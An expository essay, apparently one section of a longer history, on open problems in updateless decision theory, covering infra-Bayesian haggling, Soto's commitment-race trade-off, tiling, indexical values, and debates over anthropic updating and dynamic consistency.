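Kosoy's agents can reach different outcomes in the same game, depending on their priors, and no prior does best in every game. She argued that every decision theory has this limitation. Suppose an ideal theory led to a single outcome in every game. Two players using it in Chicken would be in identical positions, so they would have to share the benefits equally, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. With the payoffs used earlier, each could get at most 3. A rock with "straight" written on it would get 4 against the same opponent, because any sensible player who faces it will swerve, so the rock does better than the ideal theory.

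Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2009 about a piece of cardboard marked "D", for defect. If TDT agents are unlikely enough to face it, they will keep cooperating and the cardboard will win, but that does not make it more rational than they are. He was wary of relying on this argument too heavily, because a piece of cardboard marked "take only box B" does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. He thought the deciding question was who writes on the cardboard and why.

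Dai did not think the rock argument settled his puzzle. A rock is not a decision theory and never considers whether to become something else. The CDT agent can consider this, and has a good reason not to change. The argument shows that losing to some opponent does not discredit a decision theory, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to adopt UDT.

### Kosoy's corrections and Dai's doubts

Kosoy first claimed that haggling leads to Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. When Dai asked her to work through his game, she found that she had been partly confused and that some of her claims were wrong. In that game, three identical agents would all cooperate, but three agents that lower their demands at very different speeds might all defect. Even games between identical agents may allow several coalitions, and the result can be worse for everyone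 than some alternative.

Kosoy modelled rewriting oneself as a slow process of learning which faster learning method to use. In a repeated two-player game, a CDT agent that learns this way would choose haggling over CDT. For the three-player game, she claimed only that at least one version of haggling would be no worse than CDT, which doesn't give the agent a positive reason to switch. If every player can choose how slowly to lower its demands, they face a new game of Chicken, where holding out is the equivalent of driving straight. Kosoy was not sure what would happen in Chicken between a haggling agent and a CDT agent.

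She accepted that the problems were still open, but thought progress since UDT had strengthened the case for its central intuition, even if none of the old formal versions was correct. Dai said he found parts of her account plausible but had not studied the mathematics in detail. In his experience, though, an approach that seems close to solving a philosophical problem usually runs into new problems. Some people who had examined her approach closely were also less optimistic about it.

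Two gaps particularly concerned Dai. Kosoy had traced several problems on his list, including the one on indexical values, to a difficulty in a related theory that places agents inside the physical world. That theory appears to imply that experiences worse than death do not matter, and she had only candidate solutions. The second gap was how an agent should choose its prior. Dai would find an arbitrary answer unsatisfying, but Kosoy considered the choice subjective within a suitable family of priors, because each prior does well in the worlds it weights most heavily. Dai still judged most of the problems on his list to be "wide open".

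### What later work on haggling proved

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which appeared by May 2024 and expanded a draft of Kosoy's, gave an exact algorithm for a simplified setting. The agent's hypotheses specify which moves the other agents might make, but not how probable those moves are. The post proved that if one of these hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent does at least about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. A companion result extends this to an unlimited list of hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient.

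Both results concern what a single agent can secure. It remained a conjecture that agents come to cooperate with each other, supported by an informal argument about "passwords". Under a password hypothesis, if the agent plays a certain sequence of moves, the others will cooperate from then on as long as it does too. Agents that happen to finish their passwords at the same moment will start cooperating, and nothing they observe afterwards will contradict their hypotheses. They need enough such hypotheses, with sufficiently varied password lengths, to finish at the same moment before the hypotheses run out. The algorithm also assumes that no trial does permanent damage, so it does not cover opponents that respond to one defection by defecting forever.

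The post's conjecture is that either two players end up close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, or one of them gets only what it can guarantee for itself while the other makes its best response. With three players, coalitions cause further trouble. Suppose each player names a partner. Two who name each other get 10 each and the third gets nothing, but everyone gets 9 if no pair forms. Some pair will form, so a player with an equal chance of being left out expects about 6.67, less than the 9 each player would get if all three had a policy of never pairing up.

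The work also does not cover 2TDT-1CDT, the game that prompted Dai's question. Haggling agents meet the same opponents repeatedly, so an arrangement can hold once they find it, whereas agents in 2TDT-1CDT meet once and cannot tell whom they are facing. According to the post, agents who face new opponents each round cannot hold each other to an arrangement in this way, and efficient outcomes would require some new idea, even if the agents could inspect each other's internal states. Kosoy hoped to extend the theory to single games by treating earlier stages of reasoning as earlier rounds. Reviewing the post later, she disclosed that it was based on her own work and wrote that "the jury is still very much out" and that the argument for convergence was not yet even a rigorous conjecture.

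## The trade-off between learning and being exploited, 2023 to 2024

Agents that haggle can reach different outcomes in the same game because they start from different priors. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that a similar dependence on priors limits updateless agents in general. He was answering people who expected superintelligent AIs to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. He doubted that such AIs would all become updateless, or that they would bargain much better if they did.

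### What an agent loses by responding

In the mugging with a logical coin, an agent does better, as judged by its prior, if the digit of pi doesn't affect whether it pays. But the digit may be useful elsewhere, and theorems about the value of information imply that an agent often gains by learning a fact before it acts. If the agent knew exactly when the digit would be useful, it could get both benefits. In Soto's example, a quiz show host asks whether the digit is even, and the agent could commit to calculating it for the host and forgetting it right after. Usually, though, an agent can't list in advance the situations it will face or the uses a fact will have.

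The same conflict arises in Chicken. A driver who goes straight only if the other swerves avoids every crash, but gives the other driver control over the outcome.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Suppose the payoffs are again 4 for going straight alone, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash, and that some drivers always go straight while others predict the agent's policy and respond optimally. If the agent's policy is to respond to the other driver, both kinds go straight, so it swerves and gets 1. If its policy is always to go straight, it gets 0 against the fixed drivers and 4 against the adaptable ones. If a is the probability of meeting an adaptable driver, always going straight has an expected payoff of 4a, so responding is better only if a is below one quarter.

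The agent has to take the value of a from its beliefs at the time it decides. It can't study the other driver before choosing, because a choice that depends on what it finds is already a response. Soto pointed out that even thinking about what the other might do is a very rough simulation of the other, and may reveal something the agent would have been better off not responding to. If two drivers each put a at 30%, both will go straight because they expect a payoff of 1.2 instead of 1, and they will crash.

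Soto concluded that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its beliefs, which information should affect which actions. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may then conflict. They also have to decide before they interact, so they can't rely on the interaction to bring their beliefs closer together. He compared this to agents that demand different shares because they have different standards of fairness. He expected most deliberation to be safe and thought that priors extreme enough to start a race might be uncommon, but he worried that an agent could notice the danger of a race early, while its beliefs about important matters were still arbitrary.

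Other agents can exploit a dependence only if they can predict it. Soto's claim that any prediction better than chance is enough is too strong when the stakes are fixed. In the counterfactual mugging, if Omega predicts correctly with probability r, a policy of paying is worth 50r − 5 and a policy of refusing is worth 50(1 − r), so paying is better only if r exceeds 0.55. One reader suggested that agents could protect themselves by being hard to predict, for example by basing a choice on a quantum random number or on obscure details of their own past. That may keep others from exploiting them, but in a game of Chicken it also gives other drivers no reason to swerve.

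### Learning first and choosing later

Soto argued that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If the agent's procedure for choosing the facts takes all of them into account, the agent's action still depends on them all, and others can exploit that. If the procedure leaves some facts out, the agent is updateless about those facts and gains nothing from having learned them.

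Suppose a driver in a game of chicken learns that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel. If the first driver ignores such commitments except when this would cause a crash, they will swerve, so anyone who foresees this will throw out their wheel. A driver who always ignores such commitments will crash into someone whose wheel fell off. Readers suggested software designs that handle dangerous information in isolation. Soto thought these designs all faced the same choice, though one might work for particular priors, including the beliefs people hold now.

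An agent can also be updateless about some facts and not others. Soto noted that these intermediate theories cannot all be ranked by how updateless they are. If one agent updates on fact A but not fact B, and another updates on B but not A, neither is more updateless than the other.

None of the other approaches Soto reviewed removed the trade-off. Functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory, needs someone to supply a prior about how calculations affect one another. An agent using it can still enter a commitment race if committing before thinking further looks best under that prior. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann preferred to abandon talk of counterfactuals and update on everything. Soto thought that open-minded updatelessness, which lets the prior change in some ways, only helps identify which partial commitments look worthwhile, although he acknowledged that others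 disagreed.

He was more hopeful about unpublished results by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. These suggested that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and earn good payoffs in the long run. The results assume that the environment contains few "information traps", facts that an agent is worse off for learning. Theories of learning often similarly assume that no single exploratory trial does permanent damage. In a commitment race, the most important facts may be information traps.

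### The framework of 2023

Soto's argument came from a project with Demski in the summer of 2023, when Soto was a fellow of PIBBSS, a research initiative that looks for parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. The programme of the PIBBSS (2023) summer symposium lists his talk, "Constructing Logically Updateless Decision Theory", for 22 September. His CV describes the project as developing new algorithms, and lists a technical report, "Logically Updateless Decision-Making", written with Demski and Alex Appel.

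The framework uses logical inductors, so it can represent an agent that is still learning mathematics as it makes decisions, whereas functional decision theory works from the agent's beliefs at a single moment. A reader described the report's model as an ecosystem of participants that together improve a data structure the agent then uses to decide.

The report set out several desiderata for a decision theory. One was tiling, which means that an agent doesn't want to modify its later decisions. Soto described tiling as a formal version of what he called dynamic stability, which a theory has if an agent that follows it always acts as it would if it had been able to commit itself. CDT and EDT fail this test in the counterfactual mugging. The test is stricter than what philosophers call dynamic consistency, which sophisticated choice satisfies even though it doesn't pay in the counterfactual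 mugging. Another desideratum was "no existential regret". One reader found it appealing and also wanted to treat uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about the world, but thought that both led to a decision theory too messy to accept.

Tiling conflicts with learning. Soto was "pretty sure" that an agent can be completely stable only if it is completely updateless, which means choosing a course of action now and never revising it. An agent whose beliefs are still crude would be locked into whatever those beliefs recommend. But if it stays free to respond to some later discovery, there may be a situation in which, by its earlier beliefs, it would have done better to bind itself. Soto and Demski had ideas for reconciling tiling with learning, but the framework only made the trade-off look more fundamental. It left exactly what the agent should update on as a free parameter. Policy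 selection had left much the same choice open in the function f, which sets how long an agent thinks before it picks a policy.

One reader questioned whether tiling is a fair test, since the definition compares a theory only with a version of itself that can make commitments, and asked why instability should count against a theory at all. Soto did not reply to this. The usual answer is that an unstable agent would choose to change if it could.

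Demski continued to work on tiling, which concerns whether an agent would keep its way of deciding. Earlier research had studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle. Armstrong had noticed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he had not shown that they tile. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. An agent may tile even if its prior is a poor guide to other agents, since it uses that same prior to judge whether to change how it decides.

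### Yudkowsky's objection

Soto had described a commitment race in which a player, afraid to think any further, hurriedly presses a button to commit. Yudkowsky did not recognise this as updatelessness. He argued that a rational agent should never be afraid of information, unless some perverse agent punishes it for having learned something, even though the punisher loses value by doing so. For an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. It can therefore learn anything without coming into conflict with its past or counterfactual selves, so it has no reason to stay ignorant.

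Soto agreed and conceded that his picture of a frightened agent was perhaps an unfair caricature. The agent uses its prior to decide whether and how its action should depend on what it sees. It doesn't have to decide whether to look. Soto confirmed to another reader that an updateless agent can choose to respond to everything. But it can't later change its mind about which way of responding was best.

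The objection does not refute this answer. In the game of Chicken above, an agent that put a at 30% and settled on going straight can safely learn everything about the other driver. If it learns that the other driver will never swerve, it still goes straight and crashes. Learning this did not make the agent worse off, but the agent had already ruled out using the information.

The reader then argued that information should never leave an agent worse off, because the agent can always do what it would have done in ignorance. By the reader's reasoning, if an agent notices that it wants to avoid a fact, it must be about to mishandle that fact, and it can correct that part of its policy. The reader was also surprised that a stable agent could do badly in a way anyone could predict. Soto replied that only someone with better beliefs could predict the mistake. The agent could not, because its policy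 is the best one available according to its own prior.

The exchange ended with the reader's suggestion that a real updateless agent would keep improving its policy as it thought, and would always act on the best one found so far. On this view, it could use updateful reasoning wherever that scored well, so it should do at least as well as an updateful agent. The suggestion lets the agent correct early errors in calculation, but it doesn't settle how much the agent should calculate about its rivals before it acts. If the agent discovers, while looking for the best policy, that a rival has committed to going straight, the best policy it can find may be to swerve.

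Someone else doubted that updateless agents could race at all, arguing that such an agent only discovers what it was always going to do when it calculates its decision, so no agent decides "first", however long each calculation takes. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result in advance, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. While still uncertain, an agent may believe that if it settles on one action, the other is more likely to give way. The same reasoning can apply to what the agent thinks about. It may expect the other to notice, even through a rough simulation, that it is the sort of agent that studies its opponents, and to become aggressive as a result, which gives it a reason not to study them. Soto granted that there would be no race if each agent thought the other's choice was independent of its own.

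### Updating on calculations only

One reader proposed, more specifically, that agents should update on everything they calculate but remain updateless about what they observe. Such an agent still pays Omega in a counterfactual mugging that uses a physical coin. It also pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because it learns by observation that it has reached town. The reader thought that these cases, unlike muggings based on digits of pi, have real counterparts. The agent would never be penalised for thinking clearly, and commitment races would end reasonably.

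In exchange, the agent refuses to pay in the mugging with a logical coin once it knows that the digit is even, a loss the reader accepted. The agent also still gets only $1,000 in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, which the discussion did not mention. Nobody can dismiss this second loss on the grounds that the benefit would have gone to an impossible world.

The reader added that an agent which expected logical muggings could commit itself beforehand, perhaps by building another agent to face them. Soto objected that the agent would have to choose this commitment before it had thought much, and might choose badly. The reader had meant the idea only as a patch, like the one an EDT agent needs in a world full of Newcomb-like predictors. The patch weakens the case for the proposal, because an agent that can bind itself before it calculates has a reason to do so in Chicken as well. Races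 therefore end only among agents that can't or won't bind themselves.

Soto's first reply to the proposal was that no sharp line separates calculation from observation. He cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who denied that truths of logic and meaning can be cleanly separated from truths about the world. The reader thought the line was clear. Given a prior over universes and a channel for observations, whatever arrives through the channel is an observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is a calculation. A third participant argued that an agent with unlimited computing power could settle every such question of mathematics but would still need observation to find out which of several consistent worlds it was in.

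The reader's definition is precise enough to build into an agent. Oddly, though, that agent would pay Omega if it read the digit from someone else's calculator, which counts as an observation, but refuse if it did the same sum itself. Soto conceded that the philosophical difficulty might not matter in practice, and was willing to assume that all superintelligences would classify facts in the same way. The reader asked why they would need to agree when they could discuss the borderline cases, and Soto left that question open.

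He was more concerned that some other agents might not respect the line and might keep trying to gain from early commitments about calculations. Soto said he would give up such commitments himself if he were very sure that everyone else would too and had reliable ways of deterring exploitation, but this is only one of several possible equilibria. Agents could not pick it out by using "the correct decision theory" either, because they may disagree about which theory that is.

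The reader did not see why a few such agents would be a problem, and asked for a realistic case of bargaining in which logical updatelessness helps, because Soto's post seemed to show only cases where it leads to terrible decisions. Soto replied that he was short of time and suggested talking in person, so the thread contains no answer. The ultimatum game is one such case. Suppose Yudkowsky's responder, which sometimes refuses unfair offers, calculates that the proposer will demand $6 of the $10 whatever anyone does. If it updates on that result, it accepts every time. Proposers then gain by being rigid and easy to predict, and the responder can prevent this only by not letting the calculation change its answer.

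### Would greater intelligence help?

Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to coordinate well. Soto agreed that they will probably solve many problems that look impossible to people, but he distinguished problems of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, from problems that get harder as the solver improves, such as beating a copy of oneself, which improves at the same rate. He placed reliable cooperation in the second group, because more capable agents can find better ways to guarantee a fair outcome but also cleverer ways to get a little more than their share. Cooperation would become easy if the first ability grew much faster than the second, but that is an extra assumption. He had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would arrive at compatible beliefs or standards of fairness.

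He also considered whether competition would favour updateless agents. An agent that always goes straight is betting heavily on its prior. A gambler faces a similar choice when offered repeated bets that double the stake with probability 0.6 and lose it otherwise. Someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time and has about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, stakes only 20% of their money each time and avoids ruin. Soto thought updateful agents might similarly last longer because they can at least avoid conflict. But others may exploit them until they have little left, and he did not know which effect would be larger.

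One participant thought people were asking too much of decision theory, because problems with several players will never reduce to problems with one. Soto mostly agreed, but thought practical measures might make the danger very small even if no theory could remove it. For instance, if people saw an early AI about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it about something they were already confident was safe to learn, such as safe Pareto improvements. Without assuming such help, he thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or cooperate easily from the start without falling into commitment races.

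## Whether agents with indexical values must change, 2018 to 2026

An agent with indexical values can lose by learning a fact about itself, whereas the agents in Soto's examples lose by responding to facts about their rivals. In the copying case, the agent wants its future copies to help each other, but the copy that gets to choose stops wanting this once it learns which copy it is. In 2011, Dai left open whether such an agent should freeze its values, rewind them or keep them. Later writers disagreed about whether it has any reason to change.

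### Copies that negotiate

Vanessa Kosoy thinks it does. In a reply to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai's 2023 list of open problems, she compared the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone plans to wait for a larger reward but then takes a smaller, earlier one. In both cases versions of one agent disagree, though the discounter's versions are separated in time and the copies only in space.

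Kosoy accepted that such disagreements may occur in human psychology. But she thought it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so not doing so is a failure of rationality. She expected rational agents to negotiate internally until they shared one coherent set of values.

This is convincing before the copying, when either future copy might be the one that chooses, but less so afterwards. The chooser can then take 1 unit of pleasure for itself, and the other copy has nothing to offer in return for the 2 units it would like. Negotiation gives the chooser no reason to concede unless it has already agreed to do so or expects to need the other copy later.

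The conflict does not arise in Kosoy's own theory of agents that are part of the physical world. An agent may care only about its own observations, but if several copies of it exist, each copy values all the copies equally. A different problem makes the theory hard to apply to people.

### Why the theory ignored bad experiences

Under Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, what an agent values depends on which computations the universe runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) defines when a computation has run by using a finite set of "computational universes". Each lists an answer to every computation of interest, and most contain wrong answers. A history of the physical world rules out some of these universes, and a computation has run if all the remaining ones give the same answer to it. For example, once somebody has multiplied 7 by 9 on a working calculator, only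 the computational universes that list 63 as the answer remain. A person's experience also counts as a computation.

The theory uses a function called a bridge transform to work out which computations run under physical hypotheses. In the original version, an agent that thought certain computations might be running also had to allow that any others might be running in addition. This requirement, called the monotonicity principle, causes trouble because infra-Bayesian agents judge a policy by its worst expected result.

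Suppose a life of torment is worth −10, a happy life is worth 10, and a second instance of the same life adds nothing. The worst result is −10 whether or not the agent causes the torment, because the same torment may be occurring somewhere else anyway. The agent will therefore cause it in exchange for any small benefit. But the agent has a reason to create the happy life, because the worst result is 10 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* raises this problem using the example of an agent that can benefit a child by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years.

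Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. One possible solution was a different bridge transform, which the 2025 post supplies. It starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows, and adds back only those possibilities that the definitions require. The agent can now expect a world without torment if it refrains, so refraining is worth 0 rather than −10.

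This removes a technical barrier to representing human values, but it does not show that copies of a selfish person must come to agree. Kosoy had also warned that if a new transform let agents value anything at all, questions about one's place among many observers might again become matters of preference.

### Learning as a change of values

In 2022, Paul Christiano argued that the difference between EDT and UDT is better understood as a difference in what agents want. He imagined a creature whose goals change every midnight, so it pursues beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday. On Monday it would like to prevent the change, but on Tuesday it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects.

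Christiano thought he was a little like this creature. Suppose that at 7 a.m. there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8. At 7, he doesn't mind whether he stubs his toe in the world with the bell or in the silent one. After hearing the bell, he would much rather the Paul in the silent world had stubbed his toe.

To test whether he had cared about himself all along and simply learned which world was real, Christiano replaced the chance event with copying. An experimenter duplicates him and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Before the copying, he knows that he cares about both future copies. After hearing the bell, he cares mainly about the one who heard it. If he is said to have always cared about "the real me", then the meaning of that phrase has changed, which Christiano thought was equivalent to a change in his values.

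He applied the idea to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The big one holds $10,000 if a predictor expected the player to leave the small box whatever the big one contained, and is empty otherwise. A player who sees an empty big box gets $1,000 by taking the small one and nothing by leaving it. CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. Beforehand, the player would have wanted to commit to leaving it. An EDT agent could get $10,000 by not looking at the boxes.

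On Christiano's account, a selfish player who sees the empty box stops caring about the versions of themselves who see a full one. A reader pointed out that leaving the small box would not make those versions richer, only more likely to exist, which they may not care about.

The case is different for someone who would spend the money helping others. If the predictor works by simulation, a player who sees an empty box may be in a simulation, and leaving the small box may earn $10,000 for a real person outside it. An altruist who took this possibility seriously for every observation would never fully update on anything, and would make the same choice under CDT, EDT and UDT. But another reader noted that this depends on why someone is running the simulation. A different predictor might reward people who take the small box, as No-mega rewards those who refuse to pay Omega.

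Christiano no longer found it plausible that rationality fundamentally requires updating, but he also saw little force in the argument that a player must leave the small box to be reflectively stable. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, from an interview with Robert Wiblin, he described the disagreement over updatelessness as largely semantic, because different communities ask different questions and use words like "right" differently.

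Dai asked whether Christiano would modify his own mind, if he could, to go on caring about all his copies. Christiano said he would, though he saw no particular reason to undo changes that had already happened. In Dai's terms, he would freeze his values but not rewind them. Christiano argued that if an agent's values will become either A or B at random, the agent should be better off making them a suitable mixture of the two. Before copying, the agent's values are already that mixture. He was less sure that the change would be worthwhile if the agent had to give up much to make it.

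One reader compared locking in a future self's values to brainwashing a different person. Christiano agreed that an agent should generally respect its earlier and later selves' values, much as it respects those of other agents. He considered the transparent boxes an unusually clear exception, because the agent's present values are a reasonable compromise among the values of its possible successors.

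### Caring only about the real world

A critic of UDT put a related view to Dai, but denied that it involved any change of values. The critic cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act as though worlds that never happened mattered. This view need not be selfish. An altruist who cares about everyone in the heads world can refuse to pay Omega because the tails world does not exist.

Dai could not see why an agent's earlier self would want to overrule its later self if only one world is real, since the later self knows more about which world that is. He could understand such a conflict if every possible world existed and the agent gradually stopped caring about most of them, but that seemed to him an odd way to be altruistic.

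The critic answered with Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the traveller is better off if the driver predicts that he will pay, but once he reaches a cash machine in town, he is better off keeping his money. Two selves can therefore want different actions while sharing a goal, because the driver rewards a disposition to pay and the traveller in town already has the lift. Whether this counts as a difference in values seems partly a question of terminology, as Christiano had suggested.

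### An agent that never bound itself

The philosopher William MacAskill made a well-known case for the selfish chooser in his 2019 critique of functional decision theory. In his example, a player must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will kill anyone who takes it. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the player to take the right box. She would have left the bomb out if she had expected the player to take the left box.

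Before the player sees the bomb, a policy of taking the left-hand box even after seeing one has about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of killing them, while the other policy costs $100 almost every time. The first policy is better if the player values their life at less than $10²⁶, so an updateless player with that valuation takes the left-hand box despite seeing the bomb.

Dai used indexical values to explain why this seems wrong. Suppose the predictor simulates a player who sees a bomb. Anyone who sees a bomb might then be real or simulated. A selfish player can reason that the left-hand box will kill them if they are real, and that the choice makes no difference to them if they are simulated, because the simulation will end anyway. They therefore take the right-hand box. UDT can't recommend that box on these selfish grounds, because its utility function can't refer to "me".

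A reader replied that even a selfish player would prefer, before opening their eyes, to commit to the left-hand box, so the intuitive answer would reflect a failure to make a useful commitment. Dai agreed about the commitment, but said the player could answer that they had not made one. He did not know how to respond to this without showing that such selfish values are somehow wrong. The reader accepted that it would be rational for the player to take the right-hand box.

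The reader then suggested that the player could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only people who made no commitment and then saw the bomb. Taking the right-hand box is also best under this function. Dai saw nothing wrong with the construction, but thought the player would become selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. The player might reasonably want to think for much longer before making this change, and probably couldn't make it binding without the technology to alter their mind.

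For an agent that can still plan ahead, the reader offered a general method. If u(h, i) is how much person i selfishly values history h, the agent can adopt

u′(h) = u(h, 1) + u(h, 2) + …,

with one term for each person it might turn out to be. In the copying case, u′ counts both copies equally, so the chooser gives the pleasure away. The reader was less sure what to do in messier worlds, where the function may treat two agents alike although they make different decisions.

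### Updating on one's own existence

In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni defended agents that draw conclusions from the fact that they exist, or are awake, and then follow ordinary EDT. This anthropic updating can take several forms. Under the self-indication assumption, an agent weights each world's probability by the number of observers in it who have the agent's evidence. Sleeping Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, so on waking she gives tails a probability of 2/3. Under a more cautious rule, she rules out only worlds in which nobody has her evidence, so tails stays at 1/2.

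In one standard objection, Beauty can take one bet on Sunday and another every time she wakes. A few cents added to each bet make it slightly more attractive than it would be at these rounded figures.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Bet on waking | −$20 | +$5 on each of two days |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Sunday's bet is about even. When Beauty wakes, EDT treats her decision as evidence of what she does on every awakening, so she counts both wins on tails:

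1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0.

The extra cents make her accept, and she loses about $5 whether the coin landed heads or tails. If she had kept her probability of tails at 1/2, she would have valued the second bet at −$5 and refused it.

Critics describe her mistake as double counting, because the extra awakening raises both the probability of tails and the amount she wins on tails. Christiano illustrated this with a hundred copies of an agent, each with a calculator that is right 99% of the time. They all check the same statement, which is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, 99 calculators confirm it, and if it is false, one does. A copy whose calculator confirms the statement gives it odds of 99 to 1. But if the copy cares equally about everyone in its position, it also counts 99 copies winning if the statement is true and only one losing if it is false. It therefore uses the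 99-to-1 ratio twice and will bet at up to 9,801 to 1.

DiGiovanni answered that Beauty loses only if she can't commit herself. If someone offers her a commitment on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, and she will commit to taking only the first bet. If nobody offers one, she believes on waking that tails is likely enough to justify the second bet. The heads and tails worlds had equal weight on Sunday, but only one of them exists, so he saw no reason for her to choose as though she were still deciding on Sunday.

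He also argued that an agent shouldn't choose its beliefs to compensate for its decision theory. A CDT agent that updates the same way avoids the loss, because it counts only one $5 win on tails and refuses the second bet. The calculator bets also depend on caring equally about all the copies. If avoiding bad bets determined how to update, an agent's view of the coin would depend on whether it followed EDT and how altruistic it was.

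To support updating directly, he split the question into two parts. The first is how likely "I" am to exist in a given world. The second is how likely I am, if I exist there, to be one of the observers with my evidence. Suppose a world has N observers, n of whom have that evidence, and I am equally likely to be any of them. The probability of my evidence in that world is then

P(I exist) × n/N.

If my chance of existing grows in proportion to N, N cancels out and the result is proportional to n, as the self-indication assumption requires. If I was certain to exist, the result is n/N, a different updating rule. A critic objected that DiGiovanni had assumed that "I" could have been any observer, when one might instead say that I was always going to be this particular person. DiGiovanni had called his assumption only a plausible alternative, so the derivation shows what anthropic updating depends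 on but will not persuade someone who starts from the other view.

Dai first replied that many agents will expect their later selves to act against their present preferences, and that those that can will make themselves updateless and give up their indexical values. Most moments of thought in the universe may then belong to agents that stopped updating long ago. Dai found it strange that updating should be so rare if it is the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni did not find this strange. In his view, those agents don't update because their earlier selves committed them not to, and he has never made such a commitment.

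Dai then asked which prior a person should return to when they decide to become updateless. Someone might resolve today to use today's prior if they ever become updateless. When they do, they might think that at fifteen they would have resolved to use the prior they had then, if they had known about updatelessness, and that it was only an accident that they didn't. Dai asked why they should not act as though they had made that earlier resolution. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical predecessor. Another participant asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to set their values permanently.

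### Must a decision theory recommend itself?

DiGiovanni's defence assumes that an agent need not act as its earlier self would have wanted. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni based this on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person at two different times as two decision-makers, even if they have the same values. The earlier one may be able to bind the later one, but merely intending the later one to act in a certain way does not oblige it to do so.

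The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had challenged this view by asking why a traveller in the desert who would, if necessary, rig up a bomb to blow off his arm in town unless he paid the driver should not skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compared this to asking why the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, should not burn $5 in town because a frail, harmless driver demands it. Her son is already safe, and burning the money would not help him.

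An updateless agent might reply that it is choosing a policy and paying is the best policy even now. DiGiovanni answers that the policy is best only according to a prior that is still uncertain about something the agent has since learned, and whether to use that prior is the question in dispute. Hedden made the same objection to arguments from sure losses. Two people can predictably produce a result that is bad for both without either being irrational, and those arguments rely on the assumption that this can't be true of one person at two times.

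Philosophers call an agent a sophisticated chooser if it predicts what it will do later, instead of relying on its later self to follow a plan, and picks the best action open to it now given that prediction. Before the copying, such an agent foresees that the chooser will keep the pleasure. It expects 0.5 if it can't bind the chooser and 1 if it can, so it will give up as much as 0.5 for the binding. It never departs from its plan, because the plan already allows for what the chooser will do.

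Sophisticated choice does not reduce Sleeping Beauty's average loss. If she foresees that she will accept the bet offered when she wakes, she can avoid a certain loss by refusing Sunday's bet. But she then loses $20 on heads and gains $10 on tails, which is still an average loss of $5. To do better, she needs a way to stop herself from accepting the second bet, and she would pay almost $5 for one.

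Other philosophers do want rationality to apply across time. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Arif Ahmed's argument that the usual case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem supports requiring this. That case relies on the principle that one shouldn't choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argued that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, and Beauty's pair of bets would violate that second principle.

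The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote that discussion, has tried to state the requirement precisely. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from all the possible plans, and rationally implementable if each step is rational when the agent reaches it. He examined whether every choosable plan is implementable, but only for cases in which the agent learns nothing relevant between steps, whereas the disputes about UDT concern agents that do learn something relevant.

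According to *Dynamic rationality* (2025), most philosophers seem not to believe in rational requirements that link past and present beliefs. On their view, beliefs should simply fit the present evidence, which may include facts about what one used to believe. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), Schwarz argued against this view using cases in which an agent's evidence comes to reveal less than before about the agent's position in the world. He thinks the agent should keep the beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, because otherwise its beliefs will predictably become less accurate and it will be open to simple betting losses.

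If Schwarz is right, Hedden is wrong that rationality depends only on the present moment. But this gives limited support to UDT, because Schwarz's agent holds on to information it once had, while a UDT agent chooses as though it lacked information it has now.

Philosophers also ask whether a theory is self-recommending, meaning that an agent using it to choose among theories would choose it. This requirement is close to reflective consistency. David Lewis argued in 1971 that it makes little sense to keep trusting a method of learning if another method is better by the first one's own standards. But Derek Parfit held that a theory may be true even if it implies that people should believe a different one. DiGiovanni likewise accepted that it can be reasonable to convince oneself beforehand that updatelessness is rational, even if it isn't. No decision theory could recommend itself in every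 situation, because a predictor might pay people just for using another one.

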